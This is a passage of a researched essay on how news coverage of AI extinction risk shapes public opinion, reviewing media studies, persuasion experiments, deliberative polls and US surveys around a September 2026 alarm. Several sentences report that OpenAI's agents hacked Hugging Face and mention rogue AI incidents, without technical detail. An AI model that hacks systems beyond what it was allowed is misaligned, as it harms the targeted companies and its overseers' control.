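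The choice of articles may matter more. The researchers could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, because the pages had disappeared or required a subscription or registration, so the sample leans towards free news sites. It also leaves out Latin America and everything in other languages. An article that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph counts as much as one entirely about extinction.

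*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, used 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period. Of the articles that reported harms, 20.0% in the United States and 21.4% in Israel raised "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". This category includes ordinary weaknesses, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, as well as machines that might wipe out humanity. The figures therefore do not show that coverage is much more alarming than the first study found, or that one story in five is about doom.

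Even a small share of AI coverage can be a lot of stories. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. If 2.8% of those AI stories raised existential risk, that would be 0.28% of all news, or about four stories a week in a newspaper that publishes 200 a day. This is a rough estimate, because the 10% and 2.8% figures come from different samples and years. Still, a regular reader could see existential risk raised every week even if few of the paper's AI stories mention it.

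### Differences between countries and outlets

Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles reporting harms from Europe and the Middle East and in 6.7% of those from North America, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. African outlets mentioned it least. An outlet's political leaning mattered about as much as its region, with 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but the sample contained very few of their articles, and three out of 13 would be enough to produce that percentage.

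Allaham and colleagues found that when right-leaning American outlets covered AI safety and failures, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about what AI does badly. Brennen and colleagues had found a similar division in Britain in 2018, where left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy and right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics.

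The outlets that write most about extinction are not necessarily the most hostile to AI. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analyzed 7,840 American articles and found that liberal-leaning media showed more aversion to AI than conservative-leaning media, mainly because they worried more that it would magnify social bias. According to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023), the articles dated from May 2019 to May 2021 and came from papers such as the liberal-leaning New York Times and the conservative-leaning Wall Street Journal. Media sentiment towards AI became more negative after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, which drew attention to racial bias. The tone of AI coverage can therefore change because of events unrelated to advances in AI.

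*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Most writers did not describe AI as if it had a human mind, but some did, and AI is easier to fear when it seems to want things. The use of such language varied more by outlet than by region, so editors' habits may matter more than the country they work in.

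Some alarm is hard to count because reporters express it through comparisons. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. A program that looks for stated harms could miss such comparisons. Magalhães and Smit also found that the newspapers presented AI's arrival as inevitable and its outcome as uncertain. That portrayal resembles Goode's complaint that stories of the Singularity leave people little sense of choice.

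### September 2026

These figures all predate the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. His post had more than 110 million views on the social network X by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is a lot of attention, but views don't measure news coverage, and one person can account for several of them. There seems to be no systematic count yet of the press coverage. The media-monitoring firm CARMA analysed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets for *Perceptions of AI* (2026), but its sample ended in June.

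Coverage that autumn was almost certainly more frightening than the 7.24% average for 2022–24 suggests. News about AI risks often comes in bursts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports of AI incidents into 14 themes and found that attention to some of them was intermittent. Stories about extinction also seem to come in bursts, one after the open letters of 2023 and a larger one after Coxon's warning. An average over nearly three years is a poor guide to the worst month, and politicians may be more likely to act in that month than in an average one.

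A useful count would compare the same outlets' coverage in August and September. It would also separate articles that passed on the warning from those that attacked it, since an article that ridicules Coxon also contains the word "extinction".

### Whether the frightening stories are accurate

These counts can't show whether the press exaggerates, because that depends on how large the danger is. Reporters raised the risk of extinction in fewer than 3% of their AI stories, which was too few if Evan Hubinger's estimate of that risk is right, and too many if Robert Atkinson is right that the danger is negligible.

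They can check whether a story fairly represents its sources and includes what readers need to know, which is a narrower kind of accuracy. Some frightening stories fail this test, such as the 2015 headlines about reining in AI research. Others pass it, such as the 2026 reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, which were alarming and true.

Positive coverage can also leave readers poorly informed. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, a study of news about AI that looks for disease, found the coverage mostly positive, and much more positive than reporting on AI in general. Very few articles discussed the ethical, legal or social questions. A patient who read them would see the technology presented as progress, but would probably not learn who is responsible if it misses a tumour.

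According to *Disappointment or hype* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, coverage of AI was generally cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

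## What experiments and public discussions show about changing minds

Frightening stories matter politically only if they change what readers believe or want. Researchers can test this by showing a warning to some people but not others and comparing their answers. Experiments so far suggest that reading about extinction makes people somewhat more worried. There is less evidence that it makes them want a pause in AI development, and very little that it makes them want a lasting ban.

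### Five headlines about extinction

The largest experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 paid participants through the website Prolific. They ran three studies between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with the opening lines of the story. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

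People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the difference was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and this result did not survive a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

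The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they expected those harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third study found no such drop. People in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

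This is good evidence that extinction stories don't make readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time, because reading five extra headlines in a survey doesn't require giving anything up.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first study about a petition for responsible AI development and participants in the second about AI policies. The main text of their article gives no results for either question, so it doesn't show whether the more worried readers also wanted more restrictions.

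### Tests of support for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of such risks, asked directly about restrictions. Its first test, in December 2022, covered American and Dutch readers. As described in *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 people an article or a video about the danger, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. According to the summary, people may also favour regulation or prohibition of AI development, but it gives no figures.

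The figures come from a second test, in April 2023, of Americans only. For the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, each group of 50 people saw one news item. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, two Fox News reports and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time. Participants said before and after seeing their item whether the US government should impose a moratorium on training systems more capable than GPT-4 if the laboratories did not quickly pause voluntarily.

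| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 34% | 34% |
| No | 44% | 31% |

Support for a voluntary pause by the laboratories rose by a similar amount, from 24% to 39%. These are large changes for one news item, but even afterwards only about a third of participants clearly wanted the government to intervene. The proposed pause was for six months, so these results are not evidence of support for an indefinite ban.

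The test had no control group. Participants answered the same question twice, with an alarming item in between, and many could probably guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Some of the 13-point rise may reflect a wish to please the researchers. Groups of 50 are also too small to compare news outlets. Support for a government moratorium reached 52% among those who saw the CNBC item and 44% among those who saw CNN's, but the margin of error for each figure is about 14 points. A commenter on the study said that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated.

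The Existential Risk Observatory's companion report, *AI x-risk in the news*, found that concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The increases were smallest after the items from Fox News, the outlet participants trusted least. Distrust may explain the difference, but so may their content, since Fox's video covered the White House's response rather than an expert's plea for a pause.

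*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a better-designed test by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, who randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles warned that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. One focused only on the danger, one stressed promising work on reducing it, and one moved from fear to hope. The article focused only on danger raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

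The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause the most, though Johanna's summary does not give the size of the effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think that regulation would work. This fits the difference between the two proposals, since people may accept a pause simply to escape a danger but need some confidence in regulators to want a new agency.

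The experiment used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone may have caused the differences. Johanna also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here for the critics' fear that alarming articles increase support for stopping AI work, because it compared readers with people who had read no article.

### Which warnings persuade

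Campaigners have since tested which warnings work best. Their tests are useful for writing advertisements but are often weak evidence of whether people changed their minds. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and few will say an earnest warning had no effect.

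In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages each and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

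Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the extinction messages came last because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers outside their own experience. They did not test these explanations. The method only compares the 18 messages with one another, so the extinction messages could have come last even if they moved people strongly. The ranking also varied with age, and existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

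Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. This conflicts with the view of critics who think talk of doom is the best way to frighten voters into restricting AI. If the advice is right, campaigners could win restrictions with stories about chatbots and teenagers, without mentioning the Singularity.

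Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts arguing for AI safety rules. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described a real incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the danger as implausible.

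The improvement cannot all be due to Hugging Face, because Engagious changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI made people dumber with the complaint that AI was "dehumanizing", and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The opposing script, with its promises of miracles in health and food production, was full of weak arguments. Participants therefore never heard the best case against regulation, which they might hear in an election campaign.

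Message tests can mislead more seriously when the message is false. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises the polling firm Blue Rose Research for testing an advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. ITIF has long campaigned against what it calls alarmism, but its objection is fair. A test like this shows how voters respond to a claim when nobody disputes it, and in a real campaign opponents would.

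### Worry without support for a ban

In Engagious's first round, participants supported six safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. None of the six was a general pause or a ban. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

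People can want AI rules without fearing extinction, and those who do fear it may not want a ban. Polls have also found support for restrictions short of a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban, while the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Someone could consistently give both answers, because the pause would end once developers had proved safety.

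Fear of AI seems to affect what people want regulation to achieve more than who they want to do the regulating. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between hypothetical policies that differed in their aim (safety or innovation), who would regulate (governments or companies), and whether the rules would be national or international. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety to innovation by a much wider margin than people who did not. The two groups differed less on who should regulate and at what level. The researchers measured existing fears rather than creating them, so the study did not test the effect of scare coverage. Favouring caution may lead people to see more risk in AI, rather than the reverse.

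Information alone may do little to change policy views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modeled how survey answers depend on one another and found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information knew more about the European Union's rules. Knowing more did not directly increase their support for legal requirements, which depended more on whether they thought the existing rules were adequate. A newspaper reader may therefore learn a lot about AI from alarming stories and still conclude that the present law is enough.

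### One story and months of news

Experimenters can make participants read a warning, but most news readers skip most stories, and people who distrust an outlet may never see its warnings. An experiment may therefore overstate how much one article affects the public.

News readers also hear replies to warnings about AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of both in March 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans. Some read a sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some read that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both sentences, and a control group read neither. All then gave their views on developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers combined the three answers into one score from 0 to 4, with 4 the strongest support for AI.

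The average score was 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 among people who had read the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read both sentences scored 2.55. Only the 0.18-point gap between the warning and the hopeful sentence was statistically significant. Pictures of the Terminator and other film villains had no clear effect by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them along with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues report one combined score, which doesn't show whether the warning changed support for a ban in particular.

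Experiments can also understate the effect of the news, because a single sentence is likely to influence people less than a front page. A claim may become more believable as people hear it again from different outlets and from friends, a process that the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade. Experiments that show people a claim only once cannot detect this process. Someone who is unmoved by a first warning may take the tenth seriously, especially after an incident like the Hugging Face hack.

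Control groups have the same problem because their members also read the news. When Hoes and Gilardi began their experiment in February 2024, people had been hearing about AI and extinction for about a year. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the people who were easiest to persuade may already have changed their minds.

It is also unclear how long the effects last, because the tests described here measured people's views soon after they had read or watched something. Georgiadis's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it studied only short-term changes. Legislators may never notice a 13-point rise in support for a moratorium if it disappears within a month.

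Repeated surveys show changes over a longer period, but not what caused them. The Existential Risk Observatory explains in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that it measures awareness by asking people, without mentioning AI, to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It then counts how many include AI, robots or computers. That share was about 7% in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. It later reached 24%, and then 34% in the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

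The latest report tentatively attributes the last increase to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily covered rogue AI incidents. The events and the coverage came together, so nobody can separate their effects in these figures. People who name AI as a possible cause of extinction also don't necessarily think extinction is likely. Someone who ranks AI third, after nuclear war and a pandemic, may think the chance of it causing extinction is one in a thousand.

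### An evening at Harvard

Discussion might change minds differently from headlines, because people can question a speaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and the end, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

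The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates how much participants' answers changed. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median moved from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it, so the smallest increase it could show was 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

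Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting explanation than under the hypothesis of no overall shift. They calculated this figure by treating each change of answer as a coin toss. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, 29 upward moves out of 35 would be very surprising. This shows that the movement was not random, but the calculation would give the same figure if people had moved up only to please the speaker.

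A control group would have helped to separate these explanations. The organisers could have allotted seats by lottery and given the same two surveys, an hour apart, to people who missed out. Any rise among them would have come from something other than the talk, such as thinking about the question for longer. Attendees would still have faced social pressure from answering just after a speaker had argued for one side, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper.

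The result is hard to apply to other people because those who spend an evening on a book with that title are unlikely to be typical. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies, which may explain part of the gap. The matched results also cover only about half of the roughly 180 people present. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

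It is unclear whether self-selection makes the effect look too large or too small. The 15 participants who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised them, none lowered them, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. A random audience would include more newcomers like these, which suggests a larger effect. But newcomers who choose to attend may be unusually open to the argument, and those who stayed at home might have dismissed it. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, but the group is too small to show that knowledge protects people from alarm.

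In the survey, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Soares wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but the survey had no question about a pause or a ban, so the results can't show whether he won any support for that.

### Debates, juries and deliberative polls

The organisers of GM Nation?, Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops, knew that self-selection would be a problem because anyone could attend the public meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. To learn what less committed people thought, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public for small groups that met twice, with two weeks in between to find out more.

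As members of the small groups learned more, they became more worried about the risks and more doubtful about most of the benefits, according to the debate's steering board. They also became readier to accept some benefits, particularly in medicine and for poorer countries. A separate national survey by researchers at the University of East Anglia found many more undecided people than the questionnaires had suggested. The open meetings had therefore exaggerated public opposition, but activist attendance does not fully explain the small groups' worries. The debate did not create Europe's restrictions on modified crops, since European governments had already stopped approving new crops in the late 1990s.

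Two years later, about 20 residents of Halifax in northern England served on NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury on nanotechnology. Its backers included Greenpeace, The Guardian and a nanotechnology research centre at Cambridge University. British newspapers had recently carried stories about "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that would eat the planet. The jurors heard from witnesses over several weeks. They wanted money for useful work in health and renewable energy, safety tests that treated nanoparticles as new substances, labels in plain English, and more openness about public spending on research, but they did not ask for a ban.

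The jury's format partly explains why these demands were so specific, because the organisers asked for recommendations rather than a choice of yes, no or maybe, as a poll might. The jurors could also consider existing products that contained nanoparticles, such as sunscreen, whereas a jury on superintelligence would have no products to label.

Discussion of ordinary AI products has made people less wary. In October 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll for Meta, the owner of Facebook, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a broad sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Overall, participants viewed AI more favourably afterwards. They accepted chatbots that behave like people as long as users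 know they are talking to a machine. But Meta chose the subject, and participants considered how chatbots should behave, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Discussion alarmed people about genetically modified crops, made them more favourable to chatbots, and led a nanotechnology jury to ask for tests and labels. The outcome probably depends more on what people discuss, who speaks to them and what question they have to answer than on discussion itself. For example, a single advocate warning of extinction is likely to raise fear, while people asked by a company for advice on its product will probably talk about that product.

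A fairer test of public opinion on superintelligence would bring together a random sample of the public to question both people who want a halt and people who think a halt would do more harm. The organisers would ask separately about safety tests, a pause with conditions for ending it, and an indefinite ban, and put the same questions to a control group. They would survey everyone again six months later, after the participants had gone back to reading the news.

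## What Americans thought before and after the alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a post on X that passed 100 million views within days. His warning reached more people than any experiment could, so if frightening stories change what the public believes, the change should appear in polls from before and after that week. But the comparison only works if pollsters asked the same question both times, and few did.

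### The post and its audience

Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it do what its developers intend. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at the company, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed the idea.

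Earlier warnings from insiders had reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two others. Jan Leike's May 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post, written when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon was less senior than several of the people who had spoken before him, and his argument was much the same as theirs. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which caused no comparable alarm either. Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than the content of the warning.

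### The few questions that pollsters repeated

Some polls published during the alarm measured opinion from before it. In a Pew Research Center survey published on 16 September, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew interviewed the 3,488 respondents on 22–28 June. The 52% was no higher than Pew's figure for August 2023.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared the Pew survey with four others that also chose respondents at random. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive, and four had finished before Coxon resigned. One of these earlier surveys, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked roughly 1,300 adults the same core questions in February–March and again in June–July. A third round in the autumn would be a good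 test of the alarm's effect.

Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, comes closest to providing a before-and-after comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In March, a telephone poll of 1,397 adults had found 55% and 34%. If the September sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points, so the two-point drop could be chance, and the polls show no increase in pessimism on this question during the alarm. Pessimism had risen considerably in the year before it. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% expected more good.

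That result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that scare coverage changes minds, because the question is about daily life and Coxon's warning was not. Someone could expect AI to help with letters and shopping this year and still fear that it will kill everyone in ten years.

Quinnipiac also asked in its September poll, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% reported in headlines. Quinnipiac compared the answers about daily life with those from March, but it reported no earlier figure for survival, so readers can't tell from the 73% whether Coxon caused the concern people expressed in late September.

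The wording also makes it easy to say yes. It refers to "future" systems that "could potentially" be a threat, so a person who thinks the chance is 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned. Monmouth University asked the closest earlier question in 2023, when 56% were worried. The 17-point difference may reflect a real increase, but the two pollsters used different methods and their polls were more than three years apart.

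Britain provides another reason for caution, because concern about AI was widespread there without someone like Coxon to frighten people. In a December poll, well before the alarm, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned.

Even in late September, when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose Coxon's fear, autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

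### Concern about extinction since 2023

The longest series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April, five days after Yudkowsky's article appeared in Time, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November YouGov found 43% of 1,989 adults concerned. By the end of 2024 the share was 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and in June 2025 YouGov found 43% again. Concern did not trend upward over these two years, despite open letters, resignations and better chatbots. The fall to 36% may mean that the alarm of 2023 wore off.

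YouGov's respondents sign up to its panel themselves, and Roser excludes all such polls because they can be badly biased. He mentions an opt-in poll in which a fifth of American adults younger than 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its random panel. Such bias matters less for a trend if it stays about the same from one poll to the next.

By September 2026, liberals worried more than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a difference that the overall average doesn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% are now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This is the best evidence that fear of extinction has risen, but the rise could have come at any time in those three years. Conservatives had heard about Coxon too,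 which suggests that frightening news doesn't affect everyone the same way. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and people often adopt the views of politicians they like on unfamiliar subjects, or take the opposite view from politicians they dislike.

Democrats were also more worried than Republicans in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

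Comparing polls with different wording can produce almost any story about the trend:

- In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov and Yahoo News that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
- Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction because of AI was likely, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).
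- In September 2026, 63% of just over 2,000 adults told Politico that there was at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity. That figure comes from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

The difference in wording is a much more likely explanation for these results than fear halving in eight months and then more than doubling in three. People probably find it easier to call a chance "moderate" than to call extinction "likely".

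People also use the word "likely" loosely in surveys. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 44% thought the same of AI, but 25% also thought so of an alien invasion. That month Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about the next ten years, and only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction in that time. In the same survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

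On a question that may be more useful to politicians, only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not put it in their top two. They may not have meant the first answer very seriously, or they may have thought voting could do nothing about it. Agenda-setting theory predicts that a burst of coverage will change the share of voters who name AI as a top issue more than it changes opinions about AI itself. Repeating Jain's question in late September would have tested the alarm better than another poll asking whether people were worried.

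### Slowing down or stopping

Large majorities of Americans already wanted AI companies to be careful. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that asked people to choose between getting AI right the first time and reaching breakthroughs quickly. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between care and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI's development without mentioning any drawback of slowing it. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, that asked a similar question. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's poll on a pause and two polls from September 2026.

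| Poll | Date of poll or report | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, in Axios | May 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time | 77% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | Pause now until developers prove safety | just under two-thirds |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | about 80% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | AI is advancing too fast | 71% |
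| Politico, in Landymore | September 2026 | Pause development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, or slow down | 77% |
| AP-NORC, in Associated Press | October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The last three polls were taken after Coxon's post, but comparing them with the first four doesn't show whether support for caution rose or fell, because no two polls used the same question. AP-NORC's 64% is lower than YouGov's 71%, but only AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, so the gap may partly reflect how respondents were chosen.

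Quinnipiac's 77% combines two answers. Quinnipiac asked people which of four options came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, but more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

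Politico found 48% support for a pause and Quinnipiac found 30% support for stopping, probably because many people who support a pause when the alternative is to carry on would rather slow down if a pollster offers that choice. The 30% chose a stop with a condition attached, so they were not asking for an indefinite ban.

A question that describes a particular proposal can get a much stronger result. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. The poll came out the day after Coxon's post, so the firm had probably done most or all of the interviews before the post appeared. If so, most voters would already agree to a ban on superintelligence when a pollster described one.

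Safeguards weaker than a pause are more popular and divide people less. In June the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In September Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Its respondents also put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The parties disagree more about a pause. In Politico's poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters supported one, compared with 44% of Trump's.

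### How a warning can snowball

Coxon may have drawn a huge audience because he was right and people recognised it. Lichtenberg offers another explanation, an availability cascade, in which repetition alone makes a claim seem more plausible. Each person who repeats a warning makes it more familiar to others, some of whom repeat it in turn. Reporters then cover the reaction as well as the warning. Politicians respond to the coverage, as the Republican senator Ted Cruz did when he called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and their responses give reporters another story.

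A related process, the information cascade, can mislead even people who reason well. Suppose everyone privately judges whether a warning is true, each judgement has a 60% chance of being right, and people announce their verdicts one at a time. If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if her own judgement points the other way, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million people might endorse the verdict without adding any evidence to the first two judgements. The first two will both be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree, they will be wrong about 31% of the time (16 cases out of 52).

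A true warning can spread through either process too, perhaps after years of being ignored. The size of Coxon's audience therefore does not show that his warning was better founded than Leike's or Sharma's, nor is it evidence against the warning. The endorsements from Hubinger and Marks are stronger evidence than a million reposts, because both men knew something about Anthropic's models and plans. But they were colleagues who saw much of the same evidence, so they are not wholly independent witnesses.

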